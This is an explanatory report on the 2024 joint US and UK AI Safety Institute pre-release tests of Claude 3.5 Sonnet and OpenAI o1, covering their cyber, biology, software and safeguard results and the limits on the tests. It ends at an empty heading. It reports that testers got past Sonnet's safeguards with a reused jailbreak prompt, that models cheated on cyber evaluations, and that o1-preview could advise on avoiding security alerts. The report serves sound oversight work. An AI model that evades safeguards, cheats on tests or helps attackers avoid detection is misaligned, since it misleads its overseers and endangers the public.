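# The US–UK pre-release tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI o1, and what they showed about government capacity

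## How two governments came to test models before release

In late 2024 two government bodies, the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) and its British counterpart, the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI), tested two AI models that the public could not yet use. One was an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made by the American company Anthropic. The other was o1, made by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Both were frontier models, meaning they were among the most capable at the time. Testing by people outside the company before a model's release is usually called pre-deployment evaluation.

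US AISI was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency of the US Department of Commerce. UK AISI was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The British body became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation later that year and is now called NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

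### The promise of access

The UK moved first. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI (Sam Altman), Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis) and Anthropic (Dario Amodei) in Downing Street in May 2023. He wanted to know why they had signed a declaration that put the risks of AI alongside those of pandemics and nuclear war. He also got each of them to agree to give his government their latest models before release, so that an approximately month-old task force of British officials could test them for dangers. On 12 June, in his *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023), Sunak announced that the three companies would give the UK "early or priority access" to models for research and safety purposes.

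The phrase was vague. "Early" and "priority" access are different, since a government can have priority access to a model that is already on sale. TIME reports that officials had negotiated the wording with the companies but not the technical details, and that a small team in Downing Street was still trying to work out what the UK had obtained. It might have been the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), a copy on secure government machines, or only a link to a model running on the company's own computers. The UK asked for weights and later dropped the request.

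*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gives the UK government's reasons for testing models itself. The companies that built the most advanced systems did most of the testing, with no common standard, and nobody outside could verify the results. Some tests also required secret knowledge. A company can ask whether its model helps with a biological weapon, but the people who know in detail what would help mostly work for governments.

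### Two institutes

The task force became UK AISI in autumn 2023. Sunak announced the institute on 26 October, as Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, told a House of Lords committee in her *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023). He launched it on 2 November, the last day of an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, its job was to test new frontier models before and after release. Ian Hogarth, who had chaired the task force, stayed on as chair.

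The American institute dates from the same week. President Biden had just signed an executive order on AI, and the U.S. Department of Commerce announced in *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023) that NIST would set up a body to lead the government's work on AI safety, particularly the evaluation of the most advanced models. It would help develop testing standards, provide environments where researchers could run tests, and work with the British institute. NIST formally established it in February 2024. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, argued for testing inside government in *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), an interview at CSIS, a Washington think tank. She said that public safety and national security were core government functions, and that federal agencies already employed the specialists in cyberattack and biological risk whom a tester would need.

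On 1 April 2024 Donelan and Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, signed a memorandum linking the two institutes. In her *Remarks by U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo*, Raimondo traced it to a commitment she had made at Bletchley Park. According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluating models, including methods and infrastructure, to exchange information, to explore exchanging staff, and to carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. Anybody can test such a model without a company's permission or a release deadline, so the pre-release tests of late 2024 went well beyond what the two governments had planned in April.

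### The agreements with the companies

By then UK AISI had some experience with such tests. Its third progress report, from early 2024, recorded that the institute had begun pre-deployment testing, and in May its *Fourth progress report* (AI Security Institute, 2024) confirmed that it had tested one unnamed frontier model before deployment. In June, Anthropic released the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, later wrote that the company had worked with UK AISI on a pre-deployment test of that model, as quoted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024). The joint reports call the June version "Sonnet 3.5 (old)" and the upgrade that both institutes tested in the autumn "Sonnet 3.5 (new)".

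Companies had kept the 2023 promise unevenly. *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (Haven, 2024) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had given models to the UK before release by June 2024, but that in September it was still uncertain whether OpenAI had. It also reports that UK AISI shared test results with its American partner that summer.

On 29 August 2024, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced that US AISI had signed its own memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI, one with each company. Under these agreements, the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release, and would research with the companies how to evaluate and reduce risks. It also planned to work closely with UK AISI in giving the companies feedback on possible safety improvements.

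All of this was voluntary, and the memoranda were not legally binding, as Jackson points out. Their full text is not public, but Haven found that the announcement included no means of enforcement, no consequence for a company that ignored the results, and no definition of a finding that would call for action. Either company could have declined to sign, and could apparently have withdrawn later with little harm except to its reputation. Neither company declined or withdrew, and in May 2026 a government spokesperson told Axios that both partnerships were still running in renegotiated form (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026).

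Neither institute could delay or block a release. According to its founding paper, UK AISI was not a regulator, would not designate any system as "safe", and would have no responsibility for release decisions. A year later, Ilott and Leung, its director and chief technology officer, wrote in *Our First Year* that the tests were not "government safety certificates" and that the companies were ultimately responsible for their models. Kelly, who led the US institute, likewise told CSIS that it was "not a regulatory organization". The institutes could only tell a company what they had found and hope that it listened, which gave them a reason to stay on good terms with the companies they examined. Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, told TIME that such a relationship is hard to avoid "in a purely voluntary regime".

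### The timetable

Anthropic released Sonnet 3.5 (new) on 22 October 2024, less than eight weeks after it signed an agreement with US AISI. The institutes published their findings 28 days later, on 19 November, with an overview in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, and NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* appeared 13 days later, on 18 December.

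In both cases the institutes gave the developer their initial findings before it released the model. The developer could therefore in principle have acted on them, but everyone else learned of them only once the model was in use.

In the joint exercises, the institutes ran separate but complementary tests, each with its own tasks and staff, and published the results together. Both exercises covered biology, cyberattack, and software and AI development. The Sonnet exercise also covered safeguards, the measures meant to make a system refuse harmful requests. The partnership probably did more than these two reports cover, since Ilott and Leung mention "several joint testing exercises" with the US government since April.

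### Some terms

Some tests were simple question and answer. The more demanding tests treated the model as an agent that takes a series of actions with software tools instead of producing a single reply. The testers put the model in a virtual environment, gave it a task and some tools, and prompted it step by step until it finished or reached a maximum number of steps.

A language model cannot do this alone, because it produces only text. Other software, called the scaffold, has to pass the model's commands to the tools, return the output and keep the exchange going. The scaffold can make a large difference to the score. For example, the version of o1 that the institutes received had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, so they adjusted the prompts and added simple mechanisms to help the agent recover from errors. The published scores are those that o1 reached with these changes.

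This kind of work, adjusting prompts, tools and scaffold until a model shows what it can do, is called elicitation. An agent that fails a test because of a misplaced bracket may still be able to carry out the attack being tested, and a real attacker would fix the bracket. UK AISI had been building this skill for some time, and in May 2024 it reported that its own agents ranked in the top three on GAIA, a public benchmark for AI assistants.

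A reference model is an already public model that testers run on the same tasks for comparison. A score of 40% on an unfamiliar set of tasks is hard to interpret alone, but if a model that has been public for months scores 38%, the new one probably adds little to what an attacker could already get. For Sonnet 3.5 (new), the institutes used Sonnet 3.5 (old) and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview. For o1, they used the same two OpenAI models and both versions of Sonnet 3.5.

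Pass@1 is the average success rate of single attempts, and Pass@10 is the share of tasks that the model solves at least once in ten attempts. If an agent makes ten attempts at each of four tasks, and solves the first task every time, the second three times, the third once and the fourth never, it succeeds in 14 of 40 attempts, so Pass@1 is 35%. It solves three of the four tasks at least once, so Pass@10 is 75%. The difference comes entirely from the second and third tasks, which the agent can solve but not reliably. An agent with a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten.

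Which figure matters depends on the threat. Pass@10 is closer to the situation of someone breaking into a computer, who can often try again easily and can see when an attempt has worked. Pass@1 is a better guide for someone who has to rely on the first answer and cannot check it.

### The exercises as a capacity test

The institutes wrote the two reports as findings about models. The reports can also be read as a capacity test, as evidence of whether a state could competently examine a frontier model with the time, access and staff it had. The phrase appears in neither report, but the idea was familiar to the people involved. Hogarth headed his account of UK AISI's first year "First, we built state capacity." When the institute was launched, Amodei said in a statement published by the UK government that "government capacity to measure and monitor" AI models was critical to managing their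 risks.

A model may appear harmless because it lacks dangerous capabilities or because the test was too poor to detect them, and the score alone does not show which. The published reports also leave out some of the institutes' work. UK AISI withheld its biology findings in both cases, so outsiders cannot fully judge its capacity.

To pass, a state would first have to show that it can measure competently, using tasks that bear on the danger in question, sensible comparisons, and enough elicitation that a low score reflects the model and not a clumsy scaffold. It would also need enough time to find and correct faults in its own set-up and rerun the tests. Finally, it would need access to the version the company was actually going to release and, if the question required it, to the parts of the system that ordinary users can't see.

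The results would also have to arrive early enough to matter, which is the hardest requirement to judge. Haven, who proposed her own criteria a month before the first test, asked what would happen if the testers found a safety problem. The institutes had no power to hold a model back, so they depended on the company to act between hearing the findings and releasing the model. The dates show that there was an interval, but not whether anyone used it. TIME noted a month after the o1 report that UK AISI often does not disclose whether companies have acted on its findings.

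## What the two tests measured and found

US AISI and UK AISI used largely the same tests on both models, according to their November report on Sonnet 3.5 (new) and their December report on o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). In each exercise, staff ran the agents on practice tasks, reviewed their actions, and corrected faults in the prompts and tools before running the full set. The agents worked inside a Linux system, where they could type commands, run Python programs and edit files. For the cyber tasks, they also had software for taking compiled programs apart.

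The table gives the main scores. "Best reference" is the highest score among the reference models the institute ran on the same test in the same exercise.

| Test | Measure | Sonnet 3.5 (new) | Best reference, November | o1 | Best reference, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (US AISI) | Pass@10 | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Cyber tasks, non-expert level (UK AISI) | Pass@10 | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
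| Cyber tasks, apprentice level (UK AISI) | Pass@10 | 36% | 29% | 36% or 46% | 46% |
| MLAgentBench (US AISI) | Average score | 57% | 46% or 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK AISI) | Pass@1 | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK AISI) | Pass@1 | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |
| Machine learning (UK AISI) | Pass@1 | 5% | 0% | 2% | 2% |

The November and December columns are not comparable because the institutes changed some tasks and settings between the tests. Where the table gives two figures, the institutes' documents report different values.

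### Cyberattack

Both institutes used capture-the-flag tasks, which are security exercises that an agent solves by finding a hidden string (the "flag") in a target system. These tasks are easy to score because the agent either submits the right string or does not.

US AISI ran Cybench, a public set of 40 tasks that researchers at Stanford University had collected from four professional-level competitions. The tasks' subjects include cryptography, websites, digital forensics and the analysis of compiled programs. Each model had ten attempts at each task and up to 100 messages per attempt. Cybench also lists the fastest human team's time for each task in the original competition, and these times range from two minutes to almost 25 hours.

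Sonnet 3.5 (new) solved 13 of the 40 tasks at least once, and the best reference model solved 14. A month later o1 solved 18, and the best reference model again solved 14. o1 solved every task that any of the four reference models had solved, plus three cryptography tasks that none of them had. The gaps were smaller for single attempts (Pass@1), where Sonnet 3.5 (new) scored 26.5% against 25.8% for the best reference model, and o1 scored 34.5% against 29.8%. No model in either exercise solved any of the 16 tasks that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes.

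UK AISI used 47 tasks. It took 15 from a public student competition, and its staff and outside specialists wrote the other 32 privately, partly so that the answers would not be in models' training data. Reviewers graded each task by the skill a person would need to solve it. A "technical non-expert" might be a software engineer who knows little about security, an "apprentice" has one to three years of professional security experience, a "practitioner" has three to ten, and an "expert" is a veteran. Two higher levels represent the abilities of states, but no task was graded that high. Most tasks were at the two lowest levels and only two were at expert level, so the suite could show whether a model had reached apprentice level but could measure little beyond that.

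Sonnet 3.5 (new) solved 90% of the 29 non-expert tasks at least once in ten attempts, compared with 82% for Sonnet 3.5 (old) and 52% for GPT-4o. On the 14 apprentice tasks, Sonnet 3.5 (new) scored 36%, Sonnet 3.5 (old) 29% and GPT-4o 0%. In December, o1 solved 79% of the non-expert tasks, compared with 90% for Sonnet 3.5 (new), which was by then a reference model.

The published figures for o1 on apprentice tasks conflict. In the o1 report, the summary that opens the cyber part gives 46%, level with the best reference model, but the results section gives 36%, ten points behind it. NIST's public web overview also gives 36%. The results section lists 13 apprentice tasks, and no whole number of tasks out of 13 comes to 36%. Four would be 31%, five 38% and six 46%. Unless UK AISI left some tasks out of o1's total, 46% is more likely to be right. The 36% may have come from the subset of tasks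 on finding vulnerabilities, where o1 scored exactly that. The mistake seems to be in the write-up, not the testing, but the headline number most people saw may have been wrong.

UK AISI also took three tasks that Sonnet 3.5 (new) had failed alone and had a person give it hints or correct its steps, to find out how little help it would need to succeed. In the hardest task, the model found two of the three weaknesses but could not exploit the remaining one even with hints. In another, it was given the right approach and some partly written code but still could not produce a working program. In the last, it made a correct plan but could not carry it out. This is some of the best evidence in either report that a low score reflected the model's limits rather than a poor scaffold. The o1 report contains no comparable exercise with o1.

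In some attempts the agent found the flag but submitted it in the wrong format because the prompt was ambiguous. The institute's staff identified these cases by hand and counted them as successes. They also compared results on public and private tasks, and Sonnet 3.5 (new) did slightly worse on the private ones. It may have seen some of the public answers in training, but there were too few tasks to tell.

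### How large a difference the tests could detect

With 40 tasks, each task is worth 2.5 percentage points, so the gap between 32.5% and 35% on Cybench is a single task.

The institutes reported their averages with a standard error, which estimates how far a score would typically move if they had drawn a different 40 tasks of the same kind. For a model that solves 35% of the tasks, the standard deviation of the individual results (1 or 0) is √(0.35 × 0.65), or about 0.48. Dividing by √39, as the o1 report does, gives a standard error of 0.076, or 7.6 points. This is about three tasks, so a one-task gap does not show which model is better at this kind of work.

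o1 was probably better at such tasks than the best reference model, but its ten-point lead falls short of the usual standard of evidence. Both models faced the same 40 tasks, and o1 solved all 14 that the reference model solved and four more. If the models were equally good, each task that only one of them solved would be like a coin toss, and all four would go to the same model one time in eight, which is too often to pass the usual 95% test. Six out of six would happen about one time in 32, which would pass. If the models had faced different sets of 40 tasks, the standard error of the difference would be about 11 points, and the lead would have to be about 22 points to pass.

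The evidence can be much stronger for individual tasks. o1 solved one of the three extra cryptography tasks in all ten attempts, while the four reference models failed all 40 of their attempts at it, a difference too large to be luck. o1 solved another of the three only once in ten attempts, and that success could have been luck.

The UK suite had too few apprentice-level tasks for fine comparisons. Sonnet 3.5 (new) scored 36% and Sonnet 3.5 (old) scored 29%, a difference of one task (five against four). But the suite could detect large differences, such as the 38-point gap between Sonnet 3.5 (new) and GPT-4o on non-expert tasks, or the fall in Sonnet 3.5 (new)'s score from 90% at non-expert level to 36% at apprentice level. This may be enough for a government that mainly wants to know whether a new model is far more dangerous than those already on sale, although the suite could miss increases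 that come in small steps.

The standard errors in all of these calculations do not reflect how the results might have differed with another scaffold, as the institutes noted in the o1 report.

### Biology

US AISI tested the models on five of the eight categories in LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory research. These categories contained 600 questions on DNA and protein sequences, 33 on molecular cloning (making and copying recombinant DNA), 108 on laboratory protocols, 181 on scientific figures and 244 on tables. LAB-Bench came with scores from PhD-level biologists, so US AISI could compare the models with experts. The experts had been allowed to skip questions, but US AISI required the models to answer all of them, so it credited the experts with the success rate of a random guess on each question they had skipped.

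Because the experts had used software for the sequence and cloning questions, US AISI let the models run Python with packages for handling DNA, and repeated the test without these tools. The tools clearly improved both models' results on sequences but made little or no difference on cloning. With the tools, Sonnet 3.5 (new) did slightly better than the experts on sequences, matched them on tables, and did worse in the other three categories. o1 also matched the experts on tables but did worse on everything else. However, o1 reached the experts' level on cloning when US AISI ran those questions 20 times and took its most frequent answer to each.

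For o1, US AISI also checked how much the multiple-choice format helped. It rewrote 200 of the sequence questions so the model had to produce the answer itself, and scores generally fell. Many wrong answers were off by one, such as 380 for a length of 379. Scores from smaller sets of questions were less precise. Near 50%, the standard error is about 2 percentage points for the 600 sequence questions and about 9 for the 33 cloning questions.

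A larger difficulty is that LAB-Bench tests ordinary laboratory skills, which someone making a weapon would also need, but not knowledge of weapons. US AISI wrote that it remained uncertain how o1's biological abilities translated into real risks.

UK AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives some idea of what its withheld biology tests were finding. On its private set of more than 280 open-ended biology questions, a model first outperformed PhD-level experts at the beginning of 2024, and models first wrote feasible protocols for certain complex experiments late that year. The institute does not name the models, and its questions differ from LAB-Bench, so this does not contradict the American results. But when the public learned in late 2024 that both models were below expert level in most categories, UK AISI already had a result from its own tests that was harder to dismiss.

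### Software and AI development

The institutes tested programming partly because a model that can improve other AI systems could help someone build a dangerous one. US AISI used nine of the 13 tasks in MLAgentBench, a public benchmark in which an agent must improve a machine-learning program. In one task the agent trains a system to identify sea animals in underwater photographs, and in another it makes a language model run faster. A score of 0% means the agent did not improve on a simple starting program, and 100% means it matched the best known human result. If the starting program identifies 60% of the images correctly and the best human entry identifies 90%, an agent that reaches 75% scores 50%.

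In November, Sonnet 3.5 (new) averaged 57%. The report gives the best reference model's score as 48% in its summary and 46% in its results table, but with either figure, US AISI found no statistically significant improvement over Sonnet 3.5 (old). In December, o1 averaged 48%, about the same as o1-preview and Sonnet 3.5 (new), whose score was eight points lower than in November. These averages don't show how much an agent's attempts varied. When only the best of ten attempts at each task counted, o1 scored 81%.

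UK AISI used "task families", or groups of similar tasks, and adapted just over half of them from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Most of the tasks, such as repairing a broken server or answering a question by searching the web, would take a human expert less than an hour. In November, Sonnet 3.5 (new) led the reference models on general reasoning by 12 points, but those models were only Sonnet 3.5 (old) and GPT-4o. In December, UK AISI used a somewhat different set of tasks and added o1-preview, which scored highest, one point ahead of o1. The November lead therefore shows little about how Sonnet 3.5 (new) compared with the strongest model the public could already use.

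In software engineering, o1 scored 50% and Sonnet 3.5 (new) scored 67%, although o1's trouble with calling tools may have contributed to its lower score. The average is also based on only six task families.

Both models did very badly on the long machine-learning tasks. The first task was to repair a faulty training run, which takes an expert one to two hours. Sonnet 3.5 (new) succeeded in two of 20 attempts and o1 in one of 20. The second was to write an efficient program for removing duplicates from a large dataset, which takes about six hours, and neither model succeeded in ten attempts. The record of Sonnet 3.5 (new)'s attempts at the second task is more useful to a developer or a government than its score of 0%. UK AISI read through it and found that the model usually went straight to a plausible solution without testing its program on a small part of the data or measuring which steps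 were slow.

### Safeguards

Both institutes found that people could get around the safeguards of Sonnet 3.5 (new), and both said this was consistent with earlier research on other AI systems.

Safeguard tests are harder to grade than capture-the-flag tasks because the grader has to decide whether an answer really complies with a harmful request. UK AISI had another language model make this judgment, then checked at least 80 randomly chosen answers by hand for most combinations of model, method and question set. Humans and the automatic grader agreed more than 90% of the time in every case, and usually more than 95%. The institute also checked whether circumventing the safeguards made the model's answers worse, since a model that complies but answers badly is less dangerous. It wrote one of its question sets, a private one on criminal activity, in consultation with the Home Office, the British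 interior ministry.

### The same measures since 2024

The scores are now of historical interest because later models do much better. UK AISI wrote in its trends report that the best models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks 50% of the time in late 2025, up from just over 10% in early 2024, and that in 2025 it had tested the first model to complete any expert-level task. In April 2026, UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gave that Anthropic model a 73% success rate on expert-level tasks. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported rates of about 85% on apprentice tasks and 95% on non-expert tasks for the same model. These are average success rates, while the 36% from November 2024 was a Pass@10 score, so comparing them understates the change.

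The suite has also grown, to 96 tasks by July 2026, according to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The 70 tasks that the institute uses for comparisons over time include 19 at practitioner level and eight at expert level. Even so, the suite was barely enough to measure the newest models. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May 2026 that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the institute's six longest tasks, which each take an expert eight hours or more, on every attempt, even with a fairly low limit on how much text the model could process. Without the limit, success rates were too high for the institute to calculate how long a task the models could handle.

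Cybench is saturated. Mythos Preview solved every task it faced in every attempt, according to *Section 3*, an online summary of Anthropic's cyber tests. Anthropic ran only 35 of the 40 tasks, but these must have included at least 17 of the 22 that no model solved in the 2024 exercises. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* suggests that capture-the-flag tests in general may be nearly saturated, and calls for tests in which someone actively defends the target.

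Progress was also fast in the other domains. According to UK AISI's trends report, the success rate on software tasks that take a person at least an hour rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% by mid-2025. The institute had still found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested, but for some systems this took far more expert effort than before.

UK AISI, a government body, had built a usable scale for measuring models' cyber ability, which was changing quickly. Models mastered its cyber tasks roughly in the order of difficulty its reviewers had assigned, apprentice level before expert level. The grades therefore reflected real differences in difficulty, and the tasks that went unsolved in 2024 were hard rather than broken.

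It is much less certain that the institutes measured a given model's ability correctly, because the result depends on the scaffold and the budget. UK AISI later spent two weeks improving the scaffold around one leading model, and its score on a set of practice cyber tasks rose by nearly ten points, as much as the Cybench lead that made o1 look stronger than its rivals. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) found that models solved about 8% of its cyber tasks only when they could process at least ten million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write). UK AISI now treats a score that is still rising when the budget runs out as a lower bound. The budget probably mattered little in 2024 for Sonnet 3.5 (new), which lost less than one point on Cybench when US AISI counted only the first 50 of its 100 messages. But o1 was still solving tasks late in its attempts, after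 the other models had levelled off, so its score of 45% may have been too low.

Scores can also be too high, for example when a model cheats. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* records a July 2026 finding that models had cheated in all of the institute's cyber capability evaluations. Testers can discover cheating only by reading what the model did. In the o1 exercise, US AISI's specialists and colleagues from two other federal security agencies read transcripts for this kind of review.

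## Limits of time, access and staff

Near the start of both reports, US AISI and UK AISI told readers not to treat the results as a sign that any system was "safe or appropriate for release". They had examined a few domains at one point in time, with methods that were still changing, and a judgment of overall risk would have to consider much that they had not studied. The institutes also described more specific limits on their time, the model versions they received and what their agents could do.

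### Time

Both reports refer to a "limited period" of access before release, and NIST wrote in its overviews that the institutes also had "finite resources". Neither institute gave a number of days, but the dates set rough upper limits. US AISI had at most 54 days with Sonnet 3.5 (new), if Anthropic gave it no access before they signed their agreement on 29 August. For o1, OpenAI (2024) wrote in its system card, the safety document published with the model, that outside testers had used various versions between October and early December, so the institutes' access probably fell within that period.

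In November the institutes wrote that they could reach firmer conclusions with more time, more resources, more agent designs and observation of the model in real use. They expected users to improve the model's performance and get around its safeguards in ways the tests had missed. In December UK AISI said that time constraints and other limits of the exercise had kept it from assessing the ceiling of o1's capabilities. It had tried only one agent design in its cyber tests and had not adapted it to individual tasks. A government worried about attackers needs to know the most a model can do, so it is a serious gap that these scores give only a lower bound.

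Staff had enough time to correct some mistakes. When faults remained after the first full run of the o1 tests, they went back to the practice tasks, made further repairs and ran the whole set again.

UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from 2024, indicates roughly how long different kinds of testing take. The institute was piloting three tiers of testing and would move from one to the next if results were concerning or surprising. The most intensive tier can include human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI help. The institutes did not assign the joint exercises to tiers, so the last column of this table is inferred from their published methods.

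| Tier | Methods | Time | Closest match in the joint exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests | A few days, or 1–2 weeks with quality checks and reporting | Most of both exercises |
| Standard | Manual elicitation, new attacks on safeguards, some expert testing | 1–2 weeks | Repairs to the agents; expert probing of three cyber tasks (Sonnet only) |
| Elevated | Extensive expert testing, sometimes human uplift studies | Several weeks | None published |

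On this reading, the Sonnet exercise fell between light and standard, and the o1 exercise was closer to light. Ilott and Leung mention that UK AISI ran human uplift studies at the time, but neither report contains one. UK AISI also filled a gap in its o1 results with a finding from o1-preview, which could warn users when a technique might set off security alerts and advise them how to avoid this. It inferred that o1 probably could too.

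Light testing can be enough when a system clearly fails. When UK AISI attacked the safeguards of Sonnet 3.5 (new), it did not tune any of its attacks to the model. It reused a prompt written for Sonnet 3.5 (old), and the new model complied with 78% of one set of harmful requests on a single attempt and with 98% of them at least once in five attempts. More time could hardly have changed the conclusion. Light testing provides much weaker evidence when a model scores low on a dangerous capability. UK AISI associated its light tier of testing with low accuracy and low confidence that the tests had found a model's most advanced capabilities.

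Most of the scores in both exercises were close to those of models already on sale, so under the tiered scheme there would have been little reason to test further. If the light tests had missed a capability, nothing would have triggered the tests that might have found it. UK AISI recognised such false negatives as an open scientific question.

To save time, UK AISI designed its tests, planned the analysis and drafted the report before it received a model. Even so, in the Sonnet exercise it did not attempt some software tasks the intended number of times, and some of its records did not distinguish technical failures from failures by the agent. It believed it had corrected most of these problems. In both exercises, it did not read some transcripts of software tasks, so it may have counted a few correct answers as failures because of formatting errors.

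Testing after release could have made up for a short testing period before it. In November, US AISI and UK AISI said they planned "more extensive post-deployment evaluations" under their agreements with the companies, but they did not repeat that statement in December. The December report contains new results for the released Sonnet 3.5 (new), but only as a reference model for o1, with no safeguard tests or expert probing.

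### Access

The UK's early request for model weights failed quickly. According to TIME, the companies considered it out of the question, partly because other governments would then ask for weights too. British officials concluded that they could run their planned tests through a chat interface and privately admitted that asking had been a mistake.

They also worried that a company could watch the tests on its own computers and adjust its model to pass them. TIME reports a compromise under which the companies would keep no logs of UK AISI's tests and would not ask individual testers to identify themselves. In return, the testers would not enter classified information. They could instead ask, for example, for detailed help with a harmless virus, on the reasoning that a model able to give that help could also give it for a dangerous one.

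The compromise weakened one of the government's arguments for doing its own tests, that some of them required secret knowledge. Officials could still use such knowledge to choose questions and judge answers, but could not include it in what they typed into the model.

UK AISI said that good testing required a "helpful-only" version of each model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. It also wanted to be able to switch safeguards on and off, fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples), and hold regular technical discussions with the company's own testers. Without such access, a tester may mistake a refusal for a lack of ability and miss something an attacker could do with the model after getting past the refusal.

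The institutes had some of this access. Anthropic gave US AISI a helpful-only version of Sonnet 3.5 (new) that was not available to the public, but the only use the institutes describe is grading answers in the safeguard tests, where an ordinary model might have refused to read harmful text. They do not mention using it to measure biological or cyber abilities, nor do they mention fine-tuning either model.

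The version of o1 that the institutes received lacked some of the safety measures planned for the public release. This may have helped the capability tests, since the model was probably less likely to refuse, but the institutes could not have tested the full protections the public would get. They did not explain why their o1 tests left out safeguards.

TIME reports that UK AISI lacked both access to model weights and the infrastructure and expertise to search them for dangers, so the weights would have been of limited use to it in 2024. Irving said that ruling out dangerous behaviour with more confidence would take far more resources, and that under the current terms some of the necessary experiments could be done only at the companies. He did not rule out asking for weights again.

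### Staff and money

Neither report says how many people worked on the tests, so the best available comparison is of budgets. In January 2025 TIME put UK AISI's public funding at £100 million ($127 million), about ten times US AISI's budget, which would therefore be roughly $13 million. TIME did not say what period these sums covered. It also reported that UK AISI had hired well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, while US AISI worked in "moldy offices in Maryland and Colorado".

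US AISI adapted public benchmarks for all its capability tests, while UK AISI had written most of its cyber tasks itself. Ilott and Leung wrote that building UK AISI's tests had taken thousands of hours.

Borrowing tools and attacks from UK AISI also let US AISI, the smaller institute, do more than its budget alone would have allowed. US AISI ran Cybench and MLAgentBench with Inspect, a testing framework that UK AISI had built and released publicly. Two of the four attacks it used against Sonnet 3.5 (new)'s safeguards came from UK AISI, which had developed one privately and modified the other from a public attack.

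US AISI could also call on the rest of the federal government. According to NIST, specialists from the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped with the cyber tests of o1, and others from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests. NIST's overview of the Sonnet exercise mentions no such help. Between the two exercises, President Biden issued a national security memorandum that told US AISI to work with the NSA on classified tests.

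The cyber specialists read transcripts and also gave opinions on how realistic the tasks were and how the models' strengths and weaknesses might matter in real attacks. The public could have learned more about the danger from those opinions than from the scores, but the o1 report does not include them.

Cost also limited some of the tests. US AISI repeated only the cloning questions 20 times, not the much larger set on DNA and protein sequences. Both institutes spent much less on each model than they would have paid a person to do the same tasks, and they warned that a larger budget might have produced higher scores.

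### The same model, tested twice

The institutes published two sets of scores for Sonnet 3.5 (new), about a month apart, because they also used it as a reference model for o1. The first set came from a version they received before release, and the second from the version on sale.

| Test | November | December | Known changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level cyber tasks (UK AISI) | 36% | 46% | 14 tasks, then 13 |
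| Cybench (US AISI) | 32.5% | 35% | Same number of tasks, attempts and messages |
| MLAgentBench (US AISI) | 57% | 49% | Nine tasks, then eight in the results; five attempts each, then ten; 60 messages, then 100; new two-hour limit on running time |

The two cyber differences are small, at one extra task each.

Single-attempt results suggest that US AISI's Cybench set-up changed between the two reports. On a web task called "back-to-the-past", four models went from 19 successes in 40 attempts to 34, a rise that is unlikely to be due to chance. Out of ten attempts each, Sonnet 3.5 (new) rose from seven successes to ten, Sonnet 3.5 (old) from four to ten, o1-preview from six to ten and GPT-4o from two to four. Three of these models had been public throughout, and the institutes list the same versions of them in both reports. US AISI may have improved its agent or repaired the task.

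The fall on MLAgentBench is more puzzling, because ten attempts and 100 messages should have made the test easier, if anything. The missing task, on predicting house prices, does not explain it. On the eight tasks that appear in both sets of results, Sonnet 3.5 (new) fell from 58% to 49%, Sonnet 3.5 (old) from 44% to 30%, and GPT-4o from 31% to 24%. (These averages are calculated from the scores for each task. The overall November average printed for GPT-4o, 22.5%, does not match its task scores, which average 34%.)

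All three models scored lower in December than in November, so the cause was probably a change in the test. The new limit on running time may explain the drop. In November each command could run for up to ten minutes, with no limit on the total. In December an attempt ended once its commands had run for two hours. The models that had used the most time in November lost the most points. Sonnet 3.5 (old) had averaged 89 minutes per attempt and fell 14 points, Sonnet 3.5 (new) had averaged 73 minutes and fell nine, and GPT-4o had averaged 59 minutes and fell seven. That fits the explanation, but three models are too few to establish it. US AISI also changed how agents submitted their work, so the cause cannot be isolated.

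A change in the test could therefore move a score by nine points or more, about as much as the lead of Sonnet 3.5 (new) over the best reference model in November. Scores from different exercises cannot show whether models are improving. Comparisons within one exercise are safer, but they still depend on which model the agent suits best. In November the institutes optimised their agents particularly for the two versions of Sonnet 3.5, which was sensible because it reduced the risk of underestimating the model they were examining. In December UK AISI developed its software agent partly by running practice tasks on Sonnet 3.5 (new) and GPT-4o, which may have put o1 at a disadvantage.

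### o1 and the faulty tools

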